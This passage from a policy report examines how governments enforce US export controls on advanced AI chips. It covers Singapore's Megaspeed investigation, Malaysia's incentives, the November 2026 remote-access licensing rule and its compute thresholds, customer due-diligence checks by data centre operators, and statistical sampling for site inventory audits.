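Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs set out the country's position in a statement of 12 November, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore does not enforce "unilateral export controls", meaning those another state imposes by itself. It expects companies to take such controls into account, however, and acts against companies that use fraud or dishonesty to get round them. The police and customs have been investigating several companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.

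In early 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users in transactions worth around $390 million. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a request from another government. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

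Fraud law has a practical advantage because prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to a supplier, but not that anyone broke American rules. It does not apply if a buyer is truthful about having a Chinese parent company and the supplier sells anyway, even if the sale breaks American law.

Singapore can use its customs powers on only part of the trade, because most of the Nvidia hardware sold through the country never entered it. Fortune reported in 2025 that about 18% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers that used Singapore as a billing address, but shipments to the country accounted for only 1–2%. Investigators are likely to learn more about sales billed in Singapore but shipped elsewhere from company records and bank transfers than from cargo inspections.

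Singapore has also worked directly with American investigators. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed that BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out a joint end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet in November 2026 the Singaporean authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. These accounts can both be true, since officers can inspect a company together without sharing the evidence that prompted the visit. According to Garekar's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026), the two governments discussed the case in Washington during a ministerial visit on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking.

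The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that by 24 November Singapore was setting up a mechanism to help enforce the American controls. The mechanism's legal basis and staffing are not public. Wong's Straits Times article, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026), adds that Singapore is checking end users and documents. Those checks could show the government who really controls the machines, which the ordinary import process may miss.

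A licence for AI data centres would go further, but Singapore has given no public sign of introducing one. The closest thing to such a sign is a remark by Jacob Helberg of the US State Department, who said on 1 December that he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) gives no criteria for such a standard and names nobody who would certify a site. On 27 November, the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers containing its chips to Singapore.

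### The other countries named in November, and the Emirates

Singapore and Malaysia responded quickly when BIS named them as diversion risks. Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Its ministries also began looking for ways to keep "trusted access" open for local businesses (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). Malaysia told its operators to comply. Johari said the rule was useful to investors because it gave them clear direction, and that he would ask Washington what it meant for licensing and for services to third parties.

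Official replies from Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are much harder to find. Their governments may be negotiating in private, or may have less to lose so far. But Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asian data centres, with Malaysia hit hardest and Thailand and Indonesia also affected. His forecast appears in a Korean news report, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Thailand and Indonesia also face an enforcement question, because the seven blacklisted companies include a Thai and an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, and how each government treats them will be better evidence of its policy than a press statement.

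The government of the United Arab Emirates should have little trouble finding out how many chips G42 has and who rents them, because the country's national security adviser chairs the company. In Malaysia, Johari has to ask a foreign government for the names of the importers. Abu Dhabi's leaders can also impose a new security requirement on G42 directly, whereas Malaysia would need a law that binds dozens of private operators and their tenants.

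But the Emirati arrangement makes independent policing harder, because one of the country's most powerful men chairs G42, the company that officials would have to police. In Malaysia the operator and the regulator are at least separate, and a newspaper or an opposition politician can ask why the regulator has not investigated the operator. The Emirates can therefore act quickly, but American officials have more reason to want their own evidence there. The Emirates' better export status suggests that the United States does not require a host to keep the state and the operator separate before trusting it.

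### The host's conflict of interest

Data centres and cloud computing made up 43.9% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts their share for the first nine months at 35.2%, or 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects. A government with that much at stake has a weak incentive to look for violations. If it finds one at a large data centre, it may lose the tenant, frighten other investors and confirm the American view that the country is a diversion risk.

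Malaysia's record fits this worry fairly well. Its best-documented enforcement is at the airport. The October shipment seized there was on its way from one Asian country to another, so no Malaysian data centre lost a customer. The government moved much more slowly towards rules for data centres. There are also innocent explanations, since customs already had trained officers and a permit rule to enforce, while the trade ministry had no such officers or rule for data centres.

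The incentives changed in November 2026, when weak policing began to cost Malaysian businesses money. YTL Power, whose data centre business had come under scrutiny over its exposure to Megaspeed, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, or an eighth, of its market value within days. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One said that no lender would lend to a company under American investigation. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that projects could struggle to raise money if they depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with American rules. American investors also accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment approved in the first nine months, compared with around 38 billion from China.

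This pressure gives Malaysia a strong reason to satisfy Washington, but not necessarily to search thoroughly. If BIS treats each violation that a host reports as proof that the host is risky, officials will report fewer. A host is more likely to look hard if the exporting state gives it credit for what it finds and penalizes it only for violations it ignored or hid. BIS's threat to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion allows for this approach, but BIS has not explained how it would distinguish tolerating violations from failing to notice them.

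Singapore is a partial exception. It opened its server investigation without waiting for an American request, and its ministers say they must protect the country's reputation as a business hub. A host whose income depends on a reputation for honest trade may police itself better than one whose income depends on filling data centres. But the investigation began with an anonymous tip, so it is weak evidence of how often Singaporean officials find such deals themselves.

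### Sovereignty and another country's export law

A host that enforces American export law uses its own police to enforce rules it did not write and cannot amend. Those rules also change quickly, and Malaysia was still asking what parts of the November rule meant after BIS released the text. Enforcement can harm diplomatic relations as well. China is one of Malaysia's largest investors, and in June 2025 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing opposed "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China".

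Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to facilitate American checks on how companies use AI chips, but insists that it is not Singapore's role to enforce other countries' export controls. In the same remarks, he said Singapore would ensure that businesses complied with the export requirements that other countries impose. Ensuring compliance seems to require some enforcement, and Singapore's new mechanism with the United States may show how much it is willing to do.

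Joint checks intrude considerably less on the host's sovereignty. The host decides whether to admit the foreign officials and sends its own officers along to see the same machines and hear the same answers. The United States can then impose its penalties at home, by blacklisting the company or prosecuting people within reach of its courts. The host keeps a veto, so the exporting state has to be ready to stop shipments if the host delays or refuses. Joint checks work better if both governments share information. Singapore's complaint about limited American help suggests that a host cannot build a case under its own law if it provides the police escort but never learns what the visitors suspect.

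The other reply is to write the duties into domestic law. Malaysia's own customs officers enforce its permit requirement, and its government can change or repeal the rule without asking Washington. Johari gave a domestic reason for going further when he said that restricted chips should be imported for use in Malaysia, not for re-export. But the permit still applies only to chips of American origin, which makes it plain that the rule is meant to support American export controls. A rule that covered every advanced AI chip, including Chinese ones, would look less like American law and would give Malaysia more information about its own industry.

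Domestic records also help a host defend itself against false claims. When BIS published its November blacklist, it listed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry replied the same day that, according to the investment agency's records, the company was neither a data centre operator nor a tenant in the country. Malaysia could correct BIS because the agency tracks operators and tenants. Malaysia has no equivalent record of the chips, so it could not answer a false claim about them in the same way.

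## Checking who uses the computing power

A register of chips can show a government where the machines are, but not who is using them. Only the operator deals with the customer directly, so governments have increasingly asked operators to do the checking. In November 2026 the United States made the need for an export licence depend on who an operator's customers are.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year from an operator in Malaysia. The operator must first confirm that the company exists and that the person signing the contract can act for it. It asks for registration papers, an address and identity documents, and checks every name against the US blacklists.

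Checking ownership takes longer because the registration papers may show only that other companies hold the shares. The operator then asks who owns those companies, and repeats the question until it reaches the ultimate parent, an owner with nobody above it.

The rules differ in how much ownership matters. The November licence requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wants due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A Chinese investor with a tenth of the shares would not normally trigger the licence requirement, yet the operator still has to find out about the investor. A separate BIS rule from September 2025 covers foreign companies in which a blacklisted firm holds 50% or more. Holland & Knight's *BIS expands impact of US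 export controls with 50 percent rule* explains that such a company faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of its owners. BIS suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so unless BIS has extended the suspension, operators have to check for such owners too.

The operator then asks what the computing is for and judges whether the answer fits what else it knows about the customer. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the Singapore order would cost about $17.5 million a year. A company with ten employees and no product should be able to explain where that money comes from.

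An operator's first check on a customer goes out of date. Companies change hands, and a customer that declared a small research project may want ten times as many chips six months later. The operator has to ask again who owns the customer and compare its use of the chips with its declared purpose. US export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, which lets an investigator reconstruct what an operator knew and when.

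If a customer's answers don't make sense, the operator can ask for more evidence, consult BIS or refuse the order. US export rules encourage companies to disclose their own violations, but they put no general duty on an operator to report a customer it has turned away. The rejected customer can then go to another operator, which has to begin its own checks without the first operator's findings.

### What an operator can see of the work

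An operator knows how many chips each customer has, how busy those chips are, and how much electricity and network traffic they use. From these measurements it can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, although plenty of work looks like neither. Training a large model tends to keep many chips busy for weeks while they exchange data constantly. Answering questions from the public tends to follow the users' day, with a lull at night.

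A cloud operator usually can't see what a model is being trained to do. A customer that rents whole servers installs its own software, and the operator doesn't routinely see the code, data or model weights. An operator that sells access to a ready-made model handles all requests and could read them if its contracts allowed. Confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the operator during processing, would prevent it from reading even those requests.

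A careful operator can be fairly confident about who its customer is and how much computing the customer uses, but it has to trust most of what the customer says the computing is for.

### The November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China), wherever that company is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) adds that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule never suspended the requirement. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them under the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

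BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old one. Besides weapons and cyber-espionage, it cites the risk that models trained on rented chips could help with disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The comparison with buying is BIS's best argument, since leasing chips gives a company that wants to train a model much the same thing as buying them.

A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case.

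That policy is more lenient than the one BIS applies to selling chips to the same companies. In January 2026, BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. An application to supply a data centre that rents chips to those companies therefore starts with better prospects than an application to sell them the chips.

Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes them as sites networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. If two linked sites each give Chinese companies access to 400 H100s, the combined 800 exceeds the threshold, although neither site exceeds it alone.

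It is less clear how an operator should count several Chinese customers at the same site. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". The word "aggregate" supports adding the customers' computing power together, and a cautious operator will do so. It then has to find out who owns even its smallest customers, because a hundred Chinese companies with eight H100s each would put it over the threshold.

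An operator whose Chinese business later grows past the threshold needs a licence even if it was not a party to the original export. US export rules normally don't apply to a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content, but a company that knows of the restricted use can't rely on this exception, even if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

The rule gives operators with existing Chinese customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so operators will have to prepare their applications before they know whether the agency will change the threshold.

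The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception exempts a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train language models. The exception therefore relies on the declared purpose, which is the hardest part of the check for an operator to verify.

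The new rule also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, and a sale of chips inside the United States is not an export.

### The five countries

BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies whether or not the buyer serves remote customers. For example, a Malaysian hospital buying advanced chips only for its own research now needs a licence. BIS gives diversion as its reason. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

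Exporters must file monthly reports to exempt companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption lifts only the country requirement, so an American operator in Johor still needs a licence if it supplies Chinese companies above the threshold.

The monthly reports and licence applications together should give BIS a fairly full record of new advanced chips entering the five countries. Malaysia has been asking Washington for the names of its chip importers, and BIS could now provide them for recent shipments if it chose to.

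### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives 759.5, so 759 chips stay under the threshold and 760 exceed it.

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's specification sheet for the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 graphics processors, lists 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, a speed-up that TPP excludes. That is 15,000 trillion per processor. The rules use the bit length that gives the highest result, which here is four, so each processor has a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

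| Processor | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Number that exceeds 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Two full GB300 racks stay below the threshold and a third goes over it. A small operator could fit all three in one room.

For training, 201 GB300 processors are less useful than 760 H100s. Nvidia designed the GB300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its TPP, but developers do much of their training at 8 or 16 bits. At those precisions, the 201 GB300s are only about two-thirds as fast as the 760 H100s. The threshold is therefore stricter for the newer chip than it looks.

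TPP also measures only speed and ignores how long the chips run. At 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for a big training run, 760 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount poses systemic risk. Over a long enough period, a customer just below the TPP threshold could do a great deal of training without anyone needing a licence.

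The abandoned Diffusion Rule's small-order exception had a higher limit of 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That limit was for ordinary buyers' purchases, and companies with a Chinese parent could not have used the exception. The November threshold is specifically for those companies, which can still rent up to 12,000,000 TPP at a data centre without triggering the new licence.

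### The January 2026 rule and the 2024 proposal

The United States also requires customer checks for sales to China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as with Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received. The US laboratory that tests each shipment can test a sample instead of every chip.

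The exporter must also get the Chinese buyer's description of how it will check its own customers, and pass this to BIS. The exporter must list all intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China and Russia. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be almost all its customers. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it does not explain how it would verify a list of customers inside China.

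One licence condition bars a buyer that rents out the chips from transferring model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. This addresses a gap, because a prohibited company could benefit from a finished model without using the chips that trained it. The condition is very hard to enforce, since copying a file of weights leaves no shipping record.

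In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identified anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would have certified their procedures to the department each year and reported when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

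The department did not finalise the proposal before President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI reporting duty, but not the order from his first term behind its identity checks. The proposal appears never to have taken effect.

| | 2024 cloud proposal | January 2026 China rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | American cloud providers and foreign resellers | The Chinese buyer, through the exporter | Exporters and data centres |
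| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Remote users, especially from eight listed places | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
| What the US government receives | Yearly certifications and reports of some training | Checking procedures and a list of remote users | Licence applications, and monthly reports on some shipments |
| Status | Apparently never finalised | In force since 15 January 2026 | In force since 19 November 2026, open to comment |

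The proposal would have covered Chinese customers of American providers inside the United States, which the November rule seems to miss. The November rule covers an independent Malaysian operator, which the proposal would have covered only if it resold an American provider's services. To know who uses advanced chips everywhere, a government would need something like both.

*US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January. The bill would regulate remote use directly under export control law, whereas BIS relied on its existing powers in November.

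### Hidden owners and the meaning of "knowledge"

Customer checks depend on accurate ownership records. An operator can ask for documents but can't compel a foreign registry or bank to confirm them, and buyers have defeated these checks by concealing whom they were acting for. Ownership registers have also become less helpful. The EU's highest court struck down the general public's access to registers of company owners in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the federal government.

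The headquarters test can also be hard to apply. For example, a technology company founded in China may have moved its management and parent company to Singapore for ordinary commercial reasons while keeping most of its engineers in Shenzhen. Two honest operators could disagree about where its headquarters are.

An exporter breaks the November rule only if it had "knowledge" that its customer was Chinese. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which the authorities can infer from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out. This gives a defence to a supplier fooled by a good forgery, but not to one that ignored a customer's obvious Chinese parent company.

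The harder case is an operator that asked few questions and saw nothing suspicious. Under BIS's long-standing guidance, exporters need not verify what a customer says unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires it. Yet BIS presents "robust due diligence" as part of complying with the November rule. It will have to make clear, in guidance or through enforcement, whether doing only a minimal check is itself a violation when that check found nothing suspicious.

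The standard gives operators some reason not to watch their customers closely, because the more they know, the more easily a prosecutor can show that they should have stopped serving a customer. The ban on deliberate ignorance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. BIS could reduce it further by promising lighter treatment to operators that find and report bad customers themselves.

### The objections

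Some people doubt that the BIS rule was written properly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that an "interim final" rule skips much of the usual process, a shortcut that agencies often keep for emergencies. This one took effect before the public could comment. It was also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The rule came out while American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had passed Nvidia chips to China, which may explain the hurry but not why BIS, which issues the licences, didn't do the drafting.

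Industry is likely to complain mainly about how computing power is counted and about the cost. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for comment, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. A week before the rule, Powers (2026), of the Washington think tank CSIS, warned in *Mind the Gap* that BIS was putting more effort into enforcement and engaging less with companies. That combination is a problem because the rule leaves so much to an operator's judgement.

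Small operators will feel the cost most, because tracing one customer's owners through several countries costs about the same whether the customer rents 100 chips or 10,000, and large cloud companies already employ people to do it. The threshold gives the smallest operators some relief, since one with fewer than 760 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed it. But this relief shrinks with each generation of chips, and it doesn't help local firms in the five named countries, which need a licence whoever their customers are.

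In *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that chip companies have consistently put their profits ahead of effective compliance, and that relying on them to carry out export controls isn't working. The criticism is fair to a manufacturer with billions in profit, but less fair to a Malaysian operator with three racks, which has neither Nvidia's money nor its knowledge of who bought what. Manufacturers have the resources to take on more of the compliance duty, although they rarely know who rents a chip after they have sold it.

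Host governments have objected more to being on the list than to the checks, and Malaysia and Singapore have mostly responded by promising to cooperate.

Customers have reason to worry about privacy. A thorough check collects copies of passports, a chart of the company's owners and a description of its research plans, all of which a competitor or foreign intelligence service would want. Ongoing monitoring also records when the customer trained a large model. Operators could reduce the risk by storing identity papers separately from usage records and deleting both once the law no longer requires keeping them. The US government could also ask for less. The January rule requires a list of names even when nobody on it is under suspicion, but BIS could have told buyers to keep the list and produce it on request.

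### What banks have learned

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and the central term in the 2024 proposal, "customer identification program", comes from American banking law. The banks' experience is the best available evidence of what such checks do at scale.

Because of customer checks, a criminal can no longer open an account under an invented name at a well-run bank. When the police investigate, they usually find a trail of documents and payments, which may be the most valuable result of the checks. Customer checks at data centres could help investigators in the same way, even if they stopped few bad customers from getting access.

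Banks' checks on their customers have a poor record of stopping criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the world's financial system. Large banks have also neglected their duties for years at a time. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years, although it had a compliance department and federal examiners throughout.

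Identifying owners is a weak point in finance too. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, even though international standards require it. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards better than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that outside pressure works where governments apply it.

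Checking customers is easier in some ways for computing operators than for banks. A bank may have millions of customers and must pick out a few suspicious transfers from a day's traffic. Very few companies need 760 H100s, each order runs to millions of dollars, and the work takes weeks or months, so an operator has time to ask questions. The chips also stay in the operator's building, so it can cut off a prohibited customer's access the same day it discovers them, though it can't recover a model the customer has already copied out.

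Nobody supervises data centres the way governments supervise banks. American banks must report suspicious activity to the Treasury, which can link a customer refused at one bank to an account at another. Federal examiners also inspect banks' procedures and can demand changes before anything goes wrong. Data centre operators have no comparable duty to report, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no comparable examiners in Johor or São Paulo.

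Large penalties and vague rules have also led many banks to close the accounts of whole groups of customers, including charities working in war zones and companies that send migrants' wages home, because checking each customer cost more than the bank earned from it. Operators may do the same with any customer that has a Chinese shareholder or founder. Much of that business would be lawful under the November rule, and some of it would probably move to data centres with Chinese chips, where operators would have no reason under American rules to ask who the customer is.

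## Inspecting sites and counting chips

Customer checks rely on documents, and an operator can have perfect documents for chips that have already left the building, so someone also has to inspect the site. Government officials, the chipmaker's staff and firms hired by the operator all carry out these inspections, comparing the machines in the building with a list of those that should be there.

### Who inspects and who sees the result

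BIS carries out end-use checks at two points. Before deciding on a licence, officials may visit a buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, they may ask to see the goods and compare serial numbers with the shipping papers. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates do much of this work, and agents fly out from the United States for the rest, all paid for by American taxpayers. The results go to BIS, and the public usually learns of a bad result only when BIS puts the company on a restriction list.

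Officials can enter only if the host government and the company let them, but BIS can penalize the company if either refuses. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes buying from American suppliers slower and harder. After another 60 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List, the main blacklist. China, which had often delayed visits, then began to arrange more of them. In August 2023, BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks.

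A chip seller pays for its own inspections and gets access through its contracts and the customer's wish to receive the next delivery. It knows the serial numbers of the chips it made, but not necessarily who ended up with them. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. The seller sees the inspection result first and decides what to tell the government. It also has a reason to hope for no sign of diversion, because if it found any, it would lose a customer and have the "knowledge" that makes further sales illegal.

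An independent firm usually works for the operator. In November 2026 Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation, hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Such a firm can enter every room and read the purchase contracts and bank records, which few visiting officials could do. But the client sets the scope, and because lawyers are leading the work, American rules on legal privilege may let Megaspeed keep the findings to itself.

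| | Government end-use check | Check by the chip seller | Audit by an independent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The exporting state | The seller | Usually the operator |
| Access | Whatever the host government and the company allow | Whatever the contract or the customer allows | Whatever the client agrees to |
| What it can count | Machines on site, against licence and shipping records | Machines on site, against its own and its partners' sales records | Machines on site, against the operator's purchase and payment records |
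| Who sees the result | The exporting state, and the host if they share it | The seller, and anyone it tells | The client, and anyone the client tells |

BIS can make the operator pay for an audit without letting it control the audit. Under a 2018 settlement of a US export control case, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators whom BIS chose and who answered to it for ten years. A similar condition on large chip licences would give BIS an inspector with an auditor's access at no cost to the taxpayer.

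### How much BIS can inspect

BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in its 2023 financial year, a record at the time. They covered every kind of controlled item in every country, and AI servers were a small part of the total. In 2024 a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia. Visiting each working data centre in Malaysia alone twice a year would take the equivalent of about 7% of the 2023 worldwide total.

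The share of checks with an unfavourable result is a poor guide to how much diversion occurs. Officials record an unfavourable result when the goods are missing, but also when the company can't produce its paperwork or nobody answers the door. BIS also chooses which buyers to check because something looks wrong, so their failure rate should be higher than that of all buyers.

Prosecution figures have a similar weakness. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice counted seventeen defendants charged with chip smuggling in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also reported that penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. These figures are good evidence that the government punishes some of the diversion it finds, but they don't show how much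 it misses.

### The inventory balance

The basic calculation in any audit of chips is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips imported − chips found − documented disposals

Suppose an operator has imported 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,200. The operator has papers for 300 that it sold under licence, scrapped or returned for repair, so 500 are unaccounted for.

Each number needs a source that the operator doesn't control. The import figure should come from customs or the server makers, and inspectors should confirm a disposal with whoever received the chips. They also need to see every warehouse, because chips waiting for installation could otherwise be mistaken for missing ones. Inspectors have to count the chips at different sites at about the same time, or the same machine could be counted twice.

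A remainder above zero is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a crime. A remainder of zero can also mislead, because an import figure that is 500 too low would hide the loss of 500 chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has used the same method on nuclear material for decades. Its inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". In 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than its records predicted, enough for more than twenty bombs. A recalculation reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, and nobody showed that any had been stolen.

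AI chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers. Plutonium has to be measured, which introduces error, and some of it gets stuck in pipes. The law is much weaker for chips, though, because no treaty gives anyone the right to demand accounts of them, inspect them or monitor them. Nuclear safeguards agreements require governments to keep accounts of their material and admit inspectors, who also leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

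### How many serial numbers to read

Reading 136,000 serial numbers at two minutes each would take one inspector about two and a half years. Inspectors therefore need to check a sample instead, and a small one can be enough.

If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − f. The chance that n chosen chips are all present is about (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is:

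1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, a random check of 59 serial numbers has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of including at least one missing chip. This chance hardly depends on the size of the site, so a sample of 59 works for 5,000 chips or 136,000.

| Share missing | Serial numbers for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Small losses take large samples to detect. A sample of 59 chips has only a 45% chance of exposing a 1% loss, and 1% of 136,000 chips is 1,360, well above the 760 H100s that trigger the November 2026 licence requirement. A sample of 299 raises the chance to 95%. Reading the numbers on 299 chips takes about ten hours, which is feasible on a two-day visit.

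The formula assumes that the inspector draws serial numbers from a complete list of the chips that should be there and asks to see those chips. An inspector who instead picks machines at random in the hall learns nothing about missing ones, since every machine picked is present. The operator must not know the numbers in advance, and the inspector must be able to check each chip wherever it is, even inside a sealed box.

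The calculation also holds only if chips go missing independently of each other, which is unlikely. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and a server that leaves takes all eight with it. An inspector who opens eight servers and reads every chip gets 64 serial numbers but has checked only eight servers. If 5% of the servers are gone, the chance of noticing is about 34%, not the 96% that 64 independent checks would give. Reading one chip in each of 59 servers would raise the chance to about 95%.

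A sample also shows only which chips were at the site on the day of the visit. They could be moved the following week, which is one argument for remote location tests that can run daily.

### One visit to G42

In late 2024 a group of American technology and national security scholars toured a data centre in the Emirates that G42 runs with Microsoft. Four of them wrote CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. CSIS arranged some of the group's meetings itself and others through the Emirati embassy. The embassy also suggested people to meet, and the delegation was free to decline.

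Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told the visitors that the site's security matched typical commercial standards in the United States. The four scholars found no evidence against this, but they questioned whether commercial-grade security would be enough in either country as AI improves and attacks by foreign states get more sophisticated. Their doubt is sensible, because companies mostly design commercial security to stop criminals and careless employees, and a foreign intelligence service has more time and money than either.

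The visitors had come to study Emirati policy, so they can't be faulted for not doing an audit. Their tour still shows how little an arranged visit can establish. They saw one site, their hosts knew they were coming, and the assessment came from the companies being assessed. They also had no list of serial numbers to compare with the racks. G42 received its first direct authorisation for advanced chips about a year later, so the visit is no evidence of how the company has handled those chips.

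Microsoft officials also told the delegation that their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment from G42's facilities. G42 valued the Chinese hardware it scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one of its representatives admitted that much of it had already depreciated heavily. Microsoft's account is more useful than a tour because its staff saw G42 keep a specific promise, but Microsoft was also G42's investor and supplier.

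### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's counts

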